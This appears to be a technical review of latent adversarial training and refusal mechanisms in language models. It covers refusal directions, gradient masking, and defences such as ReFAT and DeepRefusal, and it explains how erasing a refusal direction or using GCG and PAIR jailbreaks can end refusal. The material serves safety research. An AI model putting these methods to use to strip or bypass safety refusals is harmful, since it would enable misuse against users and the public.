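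Sheshadri and colleagues hoped to remove the harmful capability. Their loss falls if the model can no longer produce harmful answers, but it falls just as much if the model keeps the knowledge and no perturbation within the cap brings it out.

Finally, the model can lower the loss by making the attack less effective at finding harmful perturbations. The objective refers to the worst perturbation within the cap, but in practice the search takes perhaps 8 or 16 gradient steps, and training lowers the loss wherever the search stops. If the gradient misdirects the search, a problem called gradient masking, the loss can be low even though a harmful perturbation exists nearby.

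### A toy example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from a real network. An early layer writes 3 in favour of refusal. A later layer writes 1, plus $k$ times any shortfall from 3 in what it receives. The model refuses while the sum exceeds 2. A push of size $e$ against the early signal gives a sum of

$$(3-e)+(1+ke)=4-(1-k)e$$

Without correction ($k=0$), refusal fails at $e=2$. With $k=0.7$, it fails at about $e=6.7$, although the early signal is no stronger. If a researcher disables the correction, or applies the push after the later layer, a push of 2 is again enough to make refusal fail.

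A real component can correct only so much. Suppose the later layer can add at most 3. It reaches that limit when $e$ is about 4.3. Beyond that point, each further unit of push lowers the sum by a full unit, and refusal fails when $e$ reaches 5. Tests with small perturbations would miss the limit, and extrapolating from the slope near zero would put the failure at 6.7.

Suppose the developers train against pushes of size 4. Four quite different changes give the same sum, 2.8, under the training attack. The table does not account for the limit on correction.

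| What training changed | Sum under the training attack | Push that actually ends refusal | The same, with the later layer frozen | Sum after removing the early signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The later layer corrects, with $k=0.7$ | 2.8 | 6.7 | 2 | 3.1 |
| The early layer writes 5.8 instead of 3 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 1 |
| A separate signal, out of the attack's reach, adds 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
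| The attack's search goes astray and lowers the sum by only 1.2 | 2.8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If training had instead removed the harmful capability, the model could not give a harmful answer even if the sum fell to zero.

Freezing the later layer distinguishes compensation from a separate signal, whereas removing the early signal does not, because the model still refuses in both cases.

### Small gradients and misleading gradients

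Compensation makes the gradient smaller. In the toy example, correction reduces the slope from 1 to 0.3. That alone does not stop a well-designed attack, because the attack can ignore the gradient's length. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) uses the step

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\!\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert}\right)$$

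where $g_t$ is the gradient, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ the same projection as in LAT. If the later layers shrink the gradient equally in every direction, the search takes exactly the same steps as before.

An attack that multiplies the raw gradient by a fixed number is easier to weaken. With $k=0.7$, each step changes the perturbation 30% as much and each unit of perturbation does 30% as much damage, so a step does 9% as much damage as before.

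Assogba and colleagues capped the perturbations in their training attack at 6 and ran it for 16 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. If such an attack starts from zero and uses the raw gradient, the gradient's length must average at least 375 for the perturbation to reach the cap. If the average is lower, the model trains against perturbations smaller than the stated cap.

Dividing by the gradient's length does not help if the gradient is zero or points in a useless direction. Adversarial training can unintentionally produce such gradients. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training image classifiers against an attack that takes a single gradient step has at least two very different optimal solutions. One is a model that resists every small change to the image, and another is a model on which the single-step attack works badly.

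An adversarially trained version of the classifier Inception v3 had reached the bad solution. Single-step and multi-step attacks on it pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.02, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary version. Its gradient was longer than the ordinary version's (0.17 against 0.10), so a small gradient was not the problem. It misclassified 26.6% of attack images computed from its own gradient and 36.3% of those computed on a different, undefended model.

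LAT takes several steps, which should make this outcome less likely. It may still occur, since *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) reports that multi-step training can have the same problem.

### Lessons from image classifiers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), is the best-known demonstration of misleading gradients. They examined nine defences for image classifiers from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Standard LAT adds no random or non-differentiable step to the finished model, so any masking it causes would more likely be the learned kind that Tramèr and colleagues found.

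Two of the seven defences resemble error correction. PixelDefend moves an image back towards images that are likely under a generative model, then classifies the result. Its developers reported 46% accuracy under attack, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%. Defense-GAN replaces an image with the closest one that its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found misclassified images that the generator could already produce, so even a perfect correction would have left them unchanged. The real, imperfect correction was harder to attack, and their attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time.

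A jailbreak could likewise produce an activation that looks normal, such as one that occurs in ordinary helpful answers, and error correction would not change it.

Training against a weak attack can leave a model vulnerable to stronger ones, as happened with another defence, thermometer encoding. This defence turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, which blocks the usual gradient. Its developers trained the model against an attack they had adapted to the encoding and reported 80% accuracy. A better attack cut this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

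The robustness of classifiers built on language models also depends on the quality of the training attack. To save compute, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* computes its training perturbations on a copy of the model that lacks some MLP neurons. After training, GCG succeeded 26% of the time when the copy was complete, 33% when it lacked a quarter of these neurons, and 89% when it lacked half.

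### Testing for gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack's gradient is misleading:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than one with access.
- An attack of unlimited size sometimes fails.
- Random search finds failures that the gradient search misses.
- A larger size limit does not raise the success rate.

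One of these signs appears in the results for the small correcting module, where random suffixes succeeded 38% of the time on Qwen-2.5-3B and GCG only 26%. The paper suggests that random suffixes exploit a bias towards one of the two labels. The sign is also weaker evidence for text than for images, because gradient searches over text are unreliable even against undefended models. With LAT on all the weights, GCG succeeded slightly more often than random suffixes, at 10% against 6%.

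The five signs are grounds for suspecting that a defence masks its gradient, but their absence does not rule it out. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a defence that shows none of them and still masks its gradient.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports more informative tests of a defence that combines predictions from several inner layers of an image classifier. On one dataset, the classifier's accuracy was 62% under a standard set of attacks and 11% under attacks designed for the defence.

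Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the original evaluation could find a weakness that was certain to exist. They retrained the last layer so that every image had a misclassified image close to it. The original attack found one for only 60% of images, so its failure against the real defence was weak evidence that the defence worked.

They then replaced the rule that combines the layers' predictions with a simple average, computed attack images on this altered model, and tested them on the intact defence. Its accuracy was 33% on these images, compared with 54% under a direct attack, so the combining rule had mostly made the weakness hard to find.

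The same approach would work for LAT. A researcher could freeze the layers suspected of compensating, search for a harmful perturbation, and apply it to the intact model. If the perturbation succeeds where a direct search of the same size failed, those layers had kept the direct search from finding it. If it fails, that is some evidence that the layers do correct the disturbance.

Evaluators make mistakes in the other direction too. A bug in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' work allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit, and they had to correct their claims.

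Recent work on language models supports similar advice. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

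*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls such adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims. But according to Nasr and colleagues, an evaluation can only fail to prove that a defence is broken. It can't prove that the defence is robust, since a better attack may always exist.

### What each explanation predicts

The five explanations predict different results when researchers test more than the training attack. These predictions follow from the reasoning above, and a real model may combine several of the mechanisms.

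| Explanation | Larger perturbations | Perturbations at other layers | Later components frozen | Joint ablation | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compensation | Refusal holds, then may fail suddenly when correction reaches its limit | Little protection after the correcting layers | The old weakness returns | Removing a signal and its correctors together does far more damage than the separate removals suggest | Refusal fails quickly if training weakens the correctors |
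| Stronger signal | Refusal fails at a larger absolute size, but at about the same size relative to the activation | Protection wherever the stronger signal is present | Little change | Removing the strengthened signal alone is enough to end refusal | Refusal fails if training weakens that one signal |
| Extra signals | The required size grows with the number of signals | Protection until the signals merge | Little change, unless the frozen components carry a signal | Refusal survives single removals but not the removal of all signals | Training has to weaken every signal |
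| Removal | Harmful answers appear only if the perturbation itself supplies their content | Much the same at every layer | Little change | Refusal may stop, but competent harmful answers do not return | Relearning takes about as much data as in a model that never had the capability |
| Gradient masking | The same search gains little, while a better search succeeds at the original size | A perturbation found elsewhere, or on another model, may succeed | The search improves, and its result also works on the intact model | No distinctive prediction | No distinctive prediction |

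Any model fails under a large enough perturbation, so the results are meaningful only in comparison with the model before LAT. The useful measure is how much LAT changes the size of the perturbation needed to make the model fail. Researchers should also report that size relative to the length of the activation, because otherwise a model with longer activations would seem to have gained a better safeguard.

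Freezing every later component at its normal output stops those components from correcting the perturbation, but it also stops them from carrying its harmful effects, so the model may look robust for the wrong reason. It is better to freeze only the suspected correctors and compare the result with that of freezing randomly chosen components. Rushing and Nanda found that the outcome also depends on whether the normalisation factor is free to change, so researchers should test with it both fixed and free.

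A cleaner alternative would combine the earlier layers of the trained model with the later layers of the original one. This hybrid should lose most of the gain if LAT mainly taught the later layers to compensate, and keep much of it if LAT mainly strengthened the signal before the attacked layer. Layers from two versions of a model may not work well together, so the hybrid would first have to perform normally without an attack.

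Fine-tuning is the least specific of the tests because it can change every layer at once. A quick loss of refusal would be consistent with compensation, a single strengthened signal or a capability that LAT never removed.

### Whether learned compensation is real robustness

One argument for calling compensation real robustness is that an attacker who can only write prompts cannot disable the correcting layers. An attacker with access to the weights could, but they could also disable any other safeguard inside the network.

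LAT's training method supports this view. According to Nasr and colleagues, experience with image models suggests that adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only when it optimises the attacks within the training loop. LAT does this. Casper and colleagues point out that some activations cannot arise from any real input, so LAT prepares a model for disturbances that no prompt could cause.

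However, this robustness extends only to the attacks that training searched. LAT searches vectors up to a certain length at certain layers, and the changes a prompt causes are not bound by those limits. In the toy example with limited correction, a prompt that weakened the early signal by 5 would stop the model from refusing, even if no one altered its internals directly.

A prompt can also disturb many tokens at once and so get around a correction that covers only some of them. GCG attacks on a Pythia-1.4B classifier succeeded 61% of the time when the small correcting module in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* acted on only the last input token, and 26% of the time when it acted on the last 20. The paper attributes this difference to attention carrying the disturbance from uncorrected tokens to the last one.

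Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different attackers. Athalye and colleagues therefore ask developers to state exactly what an attacker can see and change, and how large the changes can be. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, since making an attack take ten times as long does not make a defence more robust.

For a model that relies on compensation, the statement also has to specify whether the later layers stay intact. The toy model with $k=0.7$ refuses under any push of up to 4 on its early signal, as long as the later layer works normally. Someone who has downloaded the model can set $k$ to zero, which lowers the limit to 2, its value before training.

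## Inspecting where refusal sits in safety-trained models

Researchers have to examine a model's refusal signal to tell whether LAT strengthened it or taught the model to correct disturbances. They usually do this with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified in 2024.

### Estimating the refusal direction

The estimate compares a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each. For layer $l$ and token position $i$, let $\mu_i^{(l)}$ be the average activation on the harmful requests and $\nu_i^{(l)}$ the average on the harmless ones. The candidate direction is the difference:

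$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

Averaging removes much of what is specific to individual requests and keeps what separates the two groups. They used the positions of the tokens that the chat format places after the user's request, where the model has read the whole request but has not started to answer.

This gives one candidate for every layer and position. The researchers used a further 32 requests of each kind to choose a direction that stopped refusals when erased, caused refusals when added and otherwise changed the model little. Because they selected the direction for its effect on refusal, the surprising result is that one existed in every model they tried, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They call this an existence proof and warn that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

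### Erasing the direction

Let $\hat r$ be the chosen direction scaled to length 1. Directional ablation replaces an activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x$$

The number $\hat r^{\top}x$ measures how far $x$ points along $\hat r$. The formula subtracts that much of $\hat r$ from $x$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $\hat r$ unchanged. For example, if $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, then $\hat r^{\top}x = 2$ and $x' = (0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $\hat r$. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the operation removes one dimension and keeps the other 4,095.

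Arditi and colleagues applied it at every token and in every layer, both before and after the MLP. General ability barely changed. Scores on MMLU and on science and mathematics tests mostly stayed within the margin of error, but accuracy fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Some of its questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse.

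Erasing the direction doesn't always end refusal. The researchers also made an equivalent change to the weights and tested it with and without each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On Llama-2-7B, the attack success rate was 79.9% without the system prompt and 22.6% with it. On Llama-2-70B, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. The prompt made little difference to the Qwen models. Any remaining refusals could not have used the erased direction, so the Llama-2 models seem to have another way to refuse that the system prompt triggers.

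### Why removing heads can do so much less

Removing whole components can affect refusal far less than removing this one direction. Srivastava and Panda (2026, *Attention Is Where You Attack*) switched off up to 20 heads that attended strongly to the system prompt in each of three chat models. At most one of the 39 to 50 refusals they checked per model disappeared. Some of these heads may never have mattered much, because a head that attends to the system prompt's safety instructions may not help produce the refusal.

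But there is a more general reason to expect the difference. The residual stream is a sum, so the amount of refusal signal in it is also a sum. If $x^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector and $o_j$ is the output of head or MLP $j$, the final vector $x$ satisfies

$$\hat r^{\top}x = \hat r^{\top}x^{(0)} + \sum_j \hat r^{\top}o_j$$

Removing a head deletes only its own term. The other terms may be enough for refusal (redundancy), and later components may increase theirs (compensation).

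A projection applied throughout the network leaves no room for either. Write $P = I - \hat r\hat r^{\top}$ for the projection and $f^{(l)}$ for what layer $l$ adds. Treating each layer as one step,

$$x^{(l+1)} = P\big(x^{(l)} + f^{(l)}(x^{(l)})\big)$$

$P$ removes anything a later layer writes along $\hat r$ before the next layer can read it, because $P\hat r = 0$. The model can still compensate, but only along other directions.

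Projecting out the refusal direction at a single layer can be enough to stop refusal if that layer is late. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that doing so in the final layer alone eliminated refusal. This fits the explanation, because no later component can write the direction back. However, the direction in the last layer may do little more than make words such as "Sorry" more likely, so the result is weak evidence about which layers determine whether the model refuses.

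Some direct evidence suggests that refusal has backups. According to Joad and colleagues, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) identified "hydra" features for refusal, which stay inactive unless earlier features are suppressed. The experimenters isolated these features with a sparse autoencoder and removed them by setting them to zero.

Evidence from Nguyen, Dras and Naseem's *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) is harder to interpret. They trained Gemma-2-9B to refuse harmful requests and then pushed one of its most influential heads towards refusal, but attack success hardly fell. They attribute this to the Hydra effect because the other heads had similar effects on refusal, but that similarity is a sign of redundancy rather than compensation.

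The refusal signal may also come mainly from outside the attention heads. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places refusal in MLP layers and blocks in the middle of the network. In Qwen3-8B, Nguyen and colleagues found that MLPs had much larger effects than heads under all three training methods they tried. Removing heads from such a model would leave most of the signal in place even if no self-repair occurred.

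Refusal sometimes depends on particular attention heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) argues that current models rely too much on a small subset of heads, and proposes switching off heads at random during training to spread safety behavior across more of them. Estimates of how many heads matter may depend on how researchers look for them. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) scores each head by ablating it, which can miss a head if others compensate for its removal.

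Some attention heads work against refusal. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from the activations. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They traced the drop to a small set of heads, mostly in deeper layers. Switching off some of these heads brought attack success below 10%, so later layers did not fully restore the suppression. Yin and colleagues still list self-repair among the limitations of this method.

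Arditi and colleagues projected each head's output onto the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B and found the eight heads that wrote most strongly along it. A more decisive experiment would be to remove those eight heads and repeat the measurement on all later heads and MLPs. This would show how much of the lost signal the model restores.

### One direction or several

The contrast with heads depends on refusal having a single direction to erase, and later work has complicated that. Joad and colleagues estimated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance, including hate speech, unanswerable questions and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between pairs of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles.

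Erasing a direction estimated from one category of requests often had little effect on refusals in general. Across three models, it removed 0 to 74% of the refusals in a mixed test set, while erasing a direction estimated from all 11 categories removed 70 to 87%. The categories therefore seem to share a core that a direction estimated from a narrow set of requests can miss. A model may appear to withstand directional ablation only because the experimenter estimated the direction from the wrong examples.

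Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of averages. They looked for directions that raised the probability of refusal steadily when added and stopped refusals when erased, with little effect on harmless requests. They then extended the search to whole regions in which every direction behaves this way. Given $N$ perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length 1, such a region is the cone

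$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}$$

The coefficients cannot be negative because a negative one would push the model away from refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Directions sampled from higher-dimensional cones worked less reliably, especially in small models.

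Perpendicular directions can still depend on one another. If $\hat r$ and $\hat v$ are at right angles, erasing $\hat v$ at one layer leaves the component along $\hat r$ unchanged at that layer. But later layers compute new outputs from the altered activation, and those outputs can have a different component along $\hat r$. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this with the usual difference-in-means direction and a second direction perpendicular to it. Erasing either one weakened the other in later layers, so in this case the network spread the damage instead of repairing it.

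They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if erasing one does not change how strongly the activations express the other at any layer:

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)},\lambda\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu},\lambda\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(x^{(l)},\mu\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\lambda},\mu\big)$$

The search penalised departures from these equalities and found several directions that nearly satisfied them and still affected refusal. Each additional direction tended to be less effective on its own. Erasing several together worked better, and in Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more ended refusal more often than erasing the difference-in-means direction.

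Erasing a single independent direction was often enough to make a model comply. If the directions were truly redundant, which would be good for safety, refusal would have survived until all of them were erased. Each direction therefore looks more like a necessary part of refusal than a backup. Erasing several had a larger effect, however, which suggests that the directions are partly redundant. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimised all of them towards the same target responses, so the directions may not correspond to fully distinct mechanisms.

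Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate. *Minionese* (2026) describes work in which Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Under some jailbreaks, a model could stop refusing a request while still representing it as harmful. A trained model's safeguard may therefore not be intact even if the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues found that models with no safety training separated the two almost as well as their safety-trained versions.

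### How training moves refusal

The position of the refusal signal depends on how developers train the model. Nguyen and colleagues trained each of three base models in three ways: on example answers, on example answers with reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful, and on pairs of better and worse answers. Each method produced a different refusal direction, and in all three models the direction learned from reasoning differed most from the other two.

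In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the signal peaked in the middle-to-late layers after training with the two methods without reasoning, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning. In Llama, the most influential component was an attention head after training on plain examples and an MLP after training with reasoning.

The layers with the largest signal sometimes differed from those with the largest effect on refusal. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, the direction was largest at layers 22 to 26, while the most influential layers were 27 or later. Pushing the first group towards refusal cut attack success by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the second. This may be partly because an earlier push leaves more layers that can act on it. Where refusal appears to sit can therefore depend on what researchers measure.

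Ordinary fine-tuning can also move the refusal signal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that refusal cones shift most in the middle-to-late layers. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that the refusal direction can change layer and token position, but the original direction may remain useful. In a Llama-2-7B chat model fine-tuned on medical data, building the original model's direction into the layer where refusal now appeared cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 31% to 4%.

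Lee and colleagues took models that had lost their refusals through harmful fine-tuning and replaced the activations at one layer with those of the original model. Refusal returned if that layer was deep enough in the network. When they repeated the fine-tuning with the layers up to that depth frozen, the models still lost refusal, and it could be restored only at a deeper layer. Finding where a safeguard can be restored evidently does not identify which layers to freeze to protect it.

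In their Llama-3.1-8B model, putting back only the original refusal direction restored little of the refusal behavior. One direction may be enough to break refusal but not to rebuild it, perhaps because the later layers no longer respond to that direction in the same way.

### Refusal after latent adversarial training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that LAT concentrates refusal in fewer directions. They had expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions, which would be plausible if it makes refusal robust to disturbances in many directions.

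They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the standard chat model, one trained against perturbations of the word embeddings, and one trained with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer. They trained the last two using Casper and colleagues' code. For each version, they estimated a refusal direction at layer 14 of 32 from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, erased it at every layer and token, and then posed 520 harmful requests. They also tried erasing directions taken from the other versions. The table gives the share of requests each version still refused.

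| Version | Its own direction erased | Standard model's direction erased | LAT model's direction erased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The LAT model refused least often when each model had its own refusal direction erased. Its difference from the standard model could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7 to 20.1% for LAT and 16.9 to 23.9% for the standard model). The model trained with embedding-space attacks refused clearly more often than both.

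However, when the same direction was erased from every version, the LAT model refused most often, whichever direction was used. With the LAT model's direction, its lead over the standard model was too large to attribute to chance, based on the confidence intervals. With the standard model's direction, the intervals overlapped slightly, and Abbas and colleagues call the improvement "not definitive".

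Much of the LAT model's apparent weakness therefore comes from the quality of its direction, which reduced refusals the most in all three models. The embedding-trained model's 38.1% refusal rate likewise seems to reflect a poorly estimated direction more than robustness, because the LAT model's direction cut it to 13.7%. An attacker who could choose among the tested directions would leave the standard model refusing 10.8% of requests, the embedding-trained model 13.7% and the LAT model 16.9%. The LAT model does slightly better on that comparison, but none of the three is well protected.

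To see how widely each version spreads the difference between harmful and harmless requests, Abbas and colleagues subtracted the activations within each pair and applied singular value decomposition. This method finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the differences as possible. If $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th singular value, direction $k$ accounts for the share

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

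LAT evidently does not necessarily spread refusal out across directions. In the LAT model, the first two directions together accounted for roughly 74% (about 54% and 20%), compared with about 54% in the standard model and 49% after embedding-space training.

Most of the increase came from the second direction, which accounted for only about 5% in the other two versions. So LAT concentrated the differences in two directions rather than one. A direction may account for a large share of the differences without controlling refusal, since harmful and harmless requests also differ in topic and wording. Erasing each direction separately would help show what each one does.

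LAT did not noticeably move refusal between layers. When Abbas and colleagues took the refusal direction from other layers, layer 14 remained the most effective in all three versions of the model. However, the LAT model gave many invalid responses when the direction came from layers 2 to 4, and they could not explain why this began at a layer earlier than the one they had perturbed.

These results have at least two possible explanations. LAT may teach the model to represent refusal as a strong signal along a few directions, which a perturbation of limited size would struggle to drown out. Alternatively, the 28 layers after the perturbation might learn to write the refusal direction back, and erasing it at every layer would remove that repair along with the original signal. Erasing the direction only in the early layers of both the LAT model and the standard one, then measuring how much of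 it returns, would distinguish these explanations.

The experiment covers one model from 2023 and one choice of layer. It used untargeted LAT, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues mainly used a targeted version against jailbreaks. The training also did not erase the refusal direction. Later methods erase it during training to make a model refuse without it.

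## Training experiments that force a model to rebuild refusal

LAT trains a model to refuse under attack but does not control which part of the network produces the refusal. Some newer methods erase the refusal direction during training, or switch off the neurons that matter most for refusal, and teach the model to refuse anyway. A model that learns this must have another way to refuse. It may now have two safeguards, or its only safeguard may have moved to another part of the network where an attacker can find it again.

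### Jailbreaks and the refusal direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, looked for what different jailbreaks have in common. They applied four kinds of jailbreak to 400 harmful requests and kept the attempts that worked. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, all four kinds pushed the activation at the end of the request against the refusal direction, much more than chance would explain.

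The researchers then reran the successful jailbreaks while holding the activation's component along the refusal direction at its average for the plain requests, and the jailbreaks largely stopped working. This result fits the idea that the jailbreaks succeed by suppressing that direction, but it is not conclusive. Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it would probably also block jailbreaks that work in some other way.

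If jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction, then erasing it during training could simulate jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues also argue that erasing it approximates the worst possible perturbation. They took requests that a model refuses, added either the refusal direction or one of 99 random vectors to the residual stream, each scaled to length 1, and measured how strongly the model still preferred a refusal to a harmful answer. The refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging of the 100 vectors.

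Comparing against 99 random vectors is a weak test of a worst case, because in a space with thousands of dimensions they are very unlikely to include one close to the most harmful direction, and networks damp random noise more than meaningful changes. A gradient search for the most harmful vector of the same length would have been a better comparison. The result also holds only for directions from the last few layers, whereas the training erases directions from about a quarter of the way through the network onwards.

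### ReFAT

Their method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), works as follows:

1. Every four training steps, run the model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and compute a new refusal direction for each layer.
2. Take a batch of harmful requests and, with probability 0.5, remove the refusal directions from their activations in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers.
3. Train the model to refuse these requests.
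4. Train it to answer harmless requests with nothing removed.

Let $x$ be a harmful request, $y$ a refusal, $H$ the activations and $R$ the part that training removes. For harmless requests $x_u$ with helpful answers $y_u$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y\mid x,H-R)\big]-(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y\mid x,H)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y_u\mid x_u)\big]$$

with $p=0.5$. The method recomputes the directions because they shift as the weights change. It needs no search for a perturbation, so each update takes about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for LAT.

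The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three automated judges. The LAT model is the one Sheshadri and colleagues released.

| Model | Training | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction erased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| | Refusal training | 4.9 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 |
| | LAT | 3.3 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 |
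| | ReFAT | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 |
| | Refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 70.0 |
| | ReFAT | 5.8 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | None | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 92.8 |
| | Refusal training | 5.1 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 44.2 |
| | ReFAT | 5.2 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 18.8 |

LAT protected Llama-3-8B against GCG slightly better than ReFAT did. But when the researchers erased the refusal direction, the LAT model was almost as unsafe as the original. ReFAT did little harm to general ability, and all three models' MMLU scores stayed within a point of the originals.

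Erasing the direction still affected the ReFAT model. It often began its answer in a friendly or playful tone, as the original Llama did, but then refused. Asked how to steal someone's identity, it opened with a joke before declining. At least some of the recovery therefore happened while the model was writing, after the first few words had changed.

Some GCG prompts still worked, often by making the model answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suspect that the requests they used to compute the refusal direction were too similar in language and style, and suggest using a more varied set.

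### Erasing the direction at random places

DeepRefusal, the method that Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, propose, computes one refusal direction $\hat r$ before training and keeps it fixed. It then erases that direction at random layers and tokens:

$$h_t^{(l)\prime}=h_t^{(l)}-Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h_t^{(l)}$$

Here $h_t^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $t$ at layer $l$, and $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. With $p=0.5$, training removes the direction from a given token at a given layer a quarter of the time. Training also teaches the model to refuse after 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, which prepares it for prefilling attacks.

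If random erasure removes the direction at one layer but not the next, the model can lower its loss by writing the direction back. This compensation gives no protection against an attack that erases the direction at every layer. Raising $p$ makes writing it back less useful.

Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with different values of $p$. They then erased either the original model's refusal direction, which was used in training, or a new direction estimated from the trained model. All figures are percentages.

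| $p$ | Attack success, original direction erased | Attack success, new direction erased | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

At $p=0.3$, the model had mostly learned to refuse without the original direction, but it relied on a new one that the standard method could find. Anyone who tested only the original direction would have thought the model secure. At $p=0.5$, this weakness nearly disappeared, but the model refused more harmless requests.

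The same setting did not work equally well on every model. In Llama-2-7B, erasing the original direction gave an attack success rate of 0.0%, but erasing the new one gave 36.9%. In Gemma-7B, erasing the new direction gave 0.0%. In the main results for Llama-3-8B, the rate was 0.2% after DeepRefusal, compared with 92.5% for the original model and 91.0% after LAT.

Xie and colleagues also checked whether the protection depended on how they estimated the refusal direction. They tried two directions based on the refusal cones of Wollschläger and colleagues, and one from a classifier that separates harmful from harmless activations. Attacks using these directions succeeded 47 to 91% of the time on the original Llama-3-8B, but at most 1.3% of the time on the DeepRefusal version.

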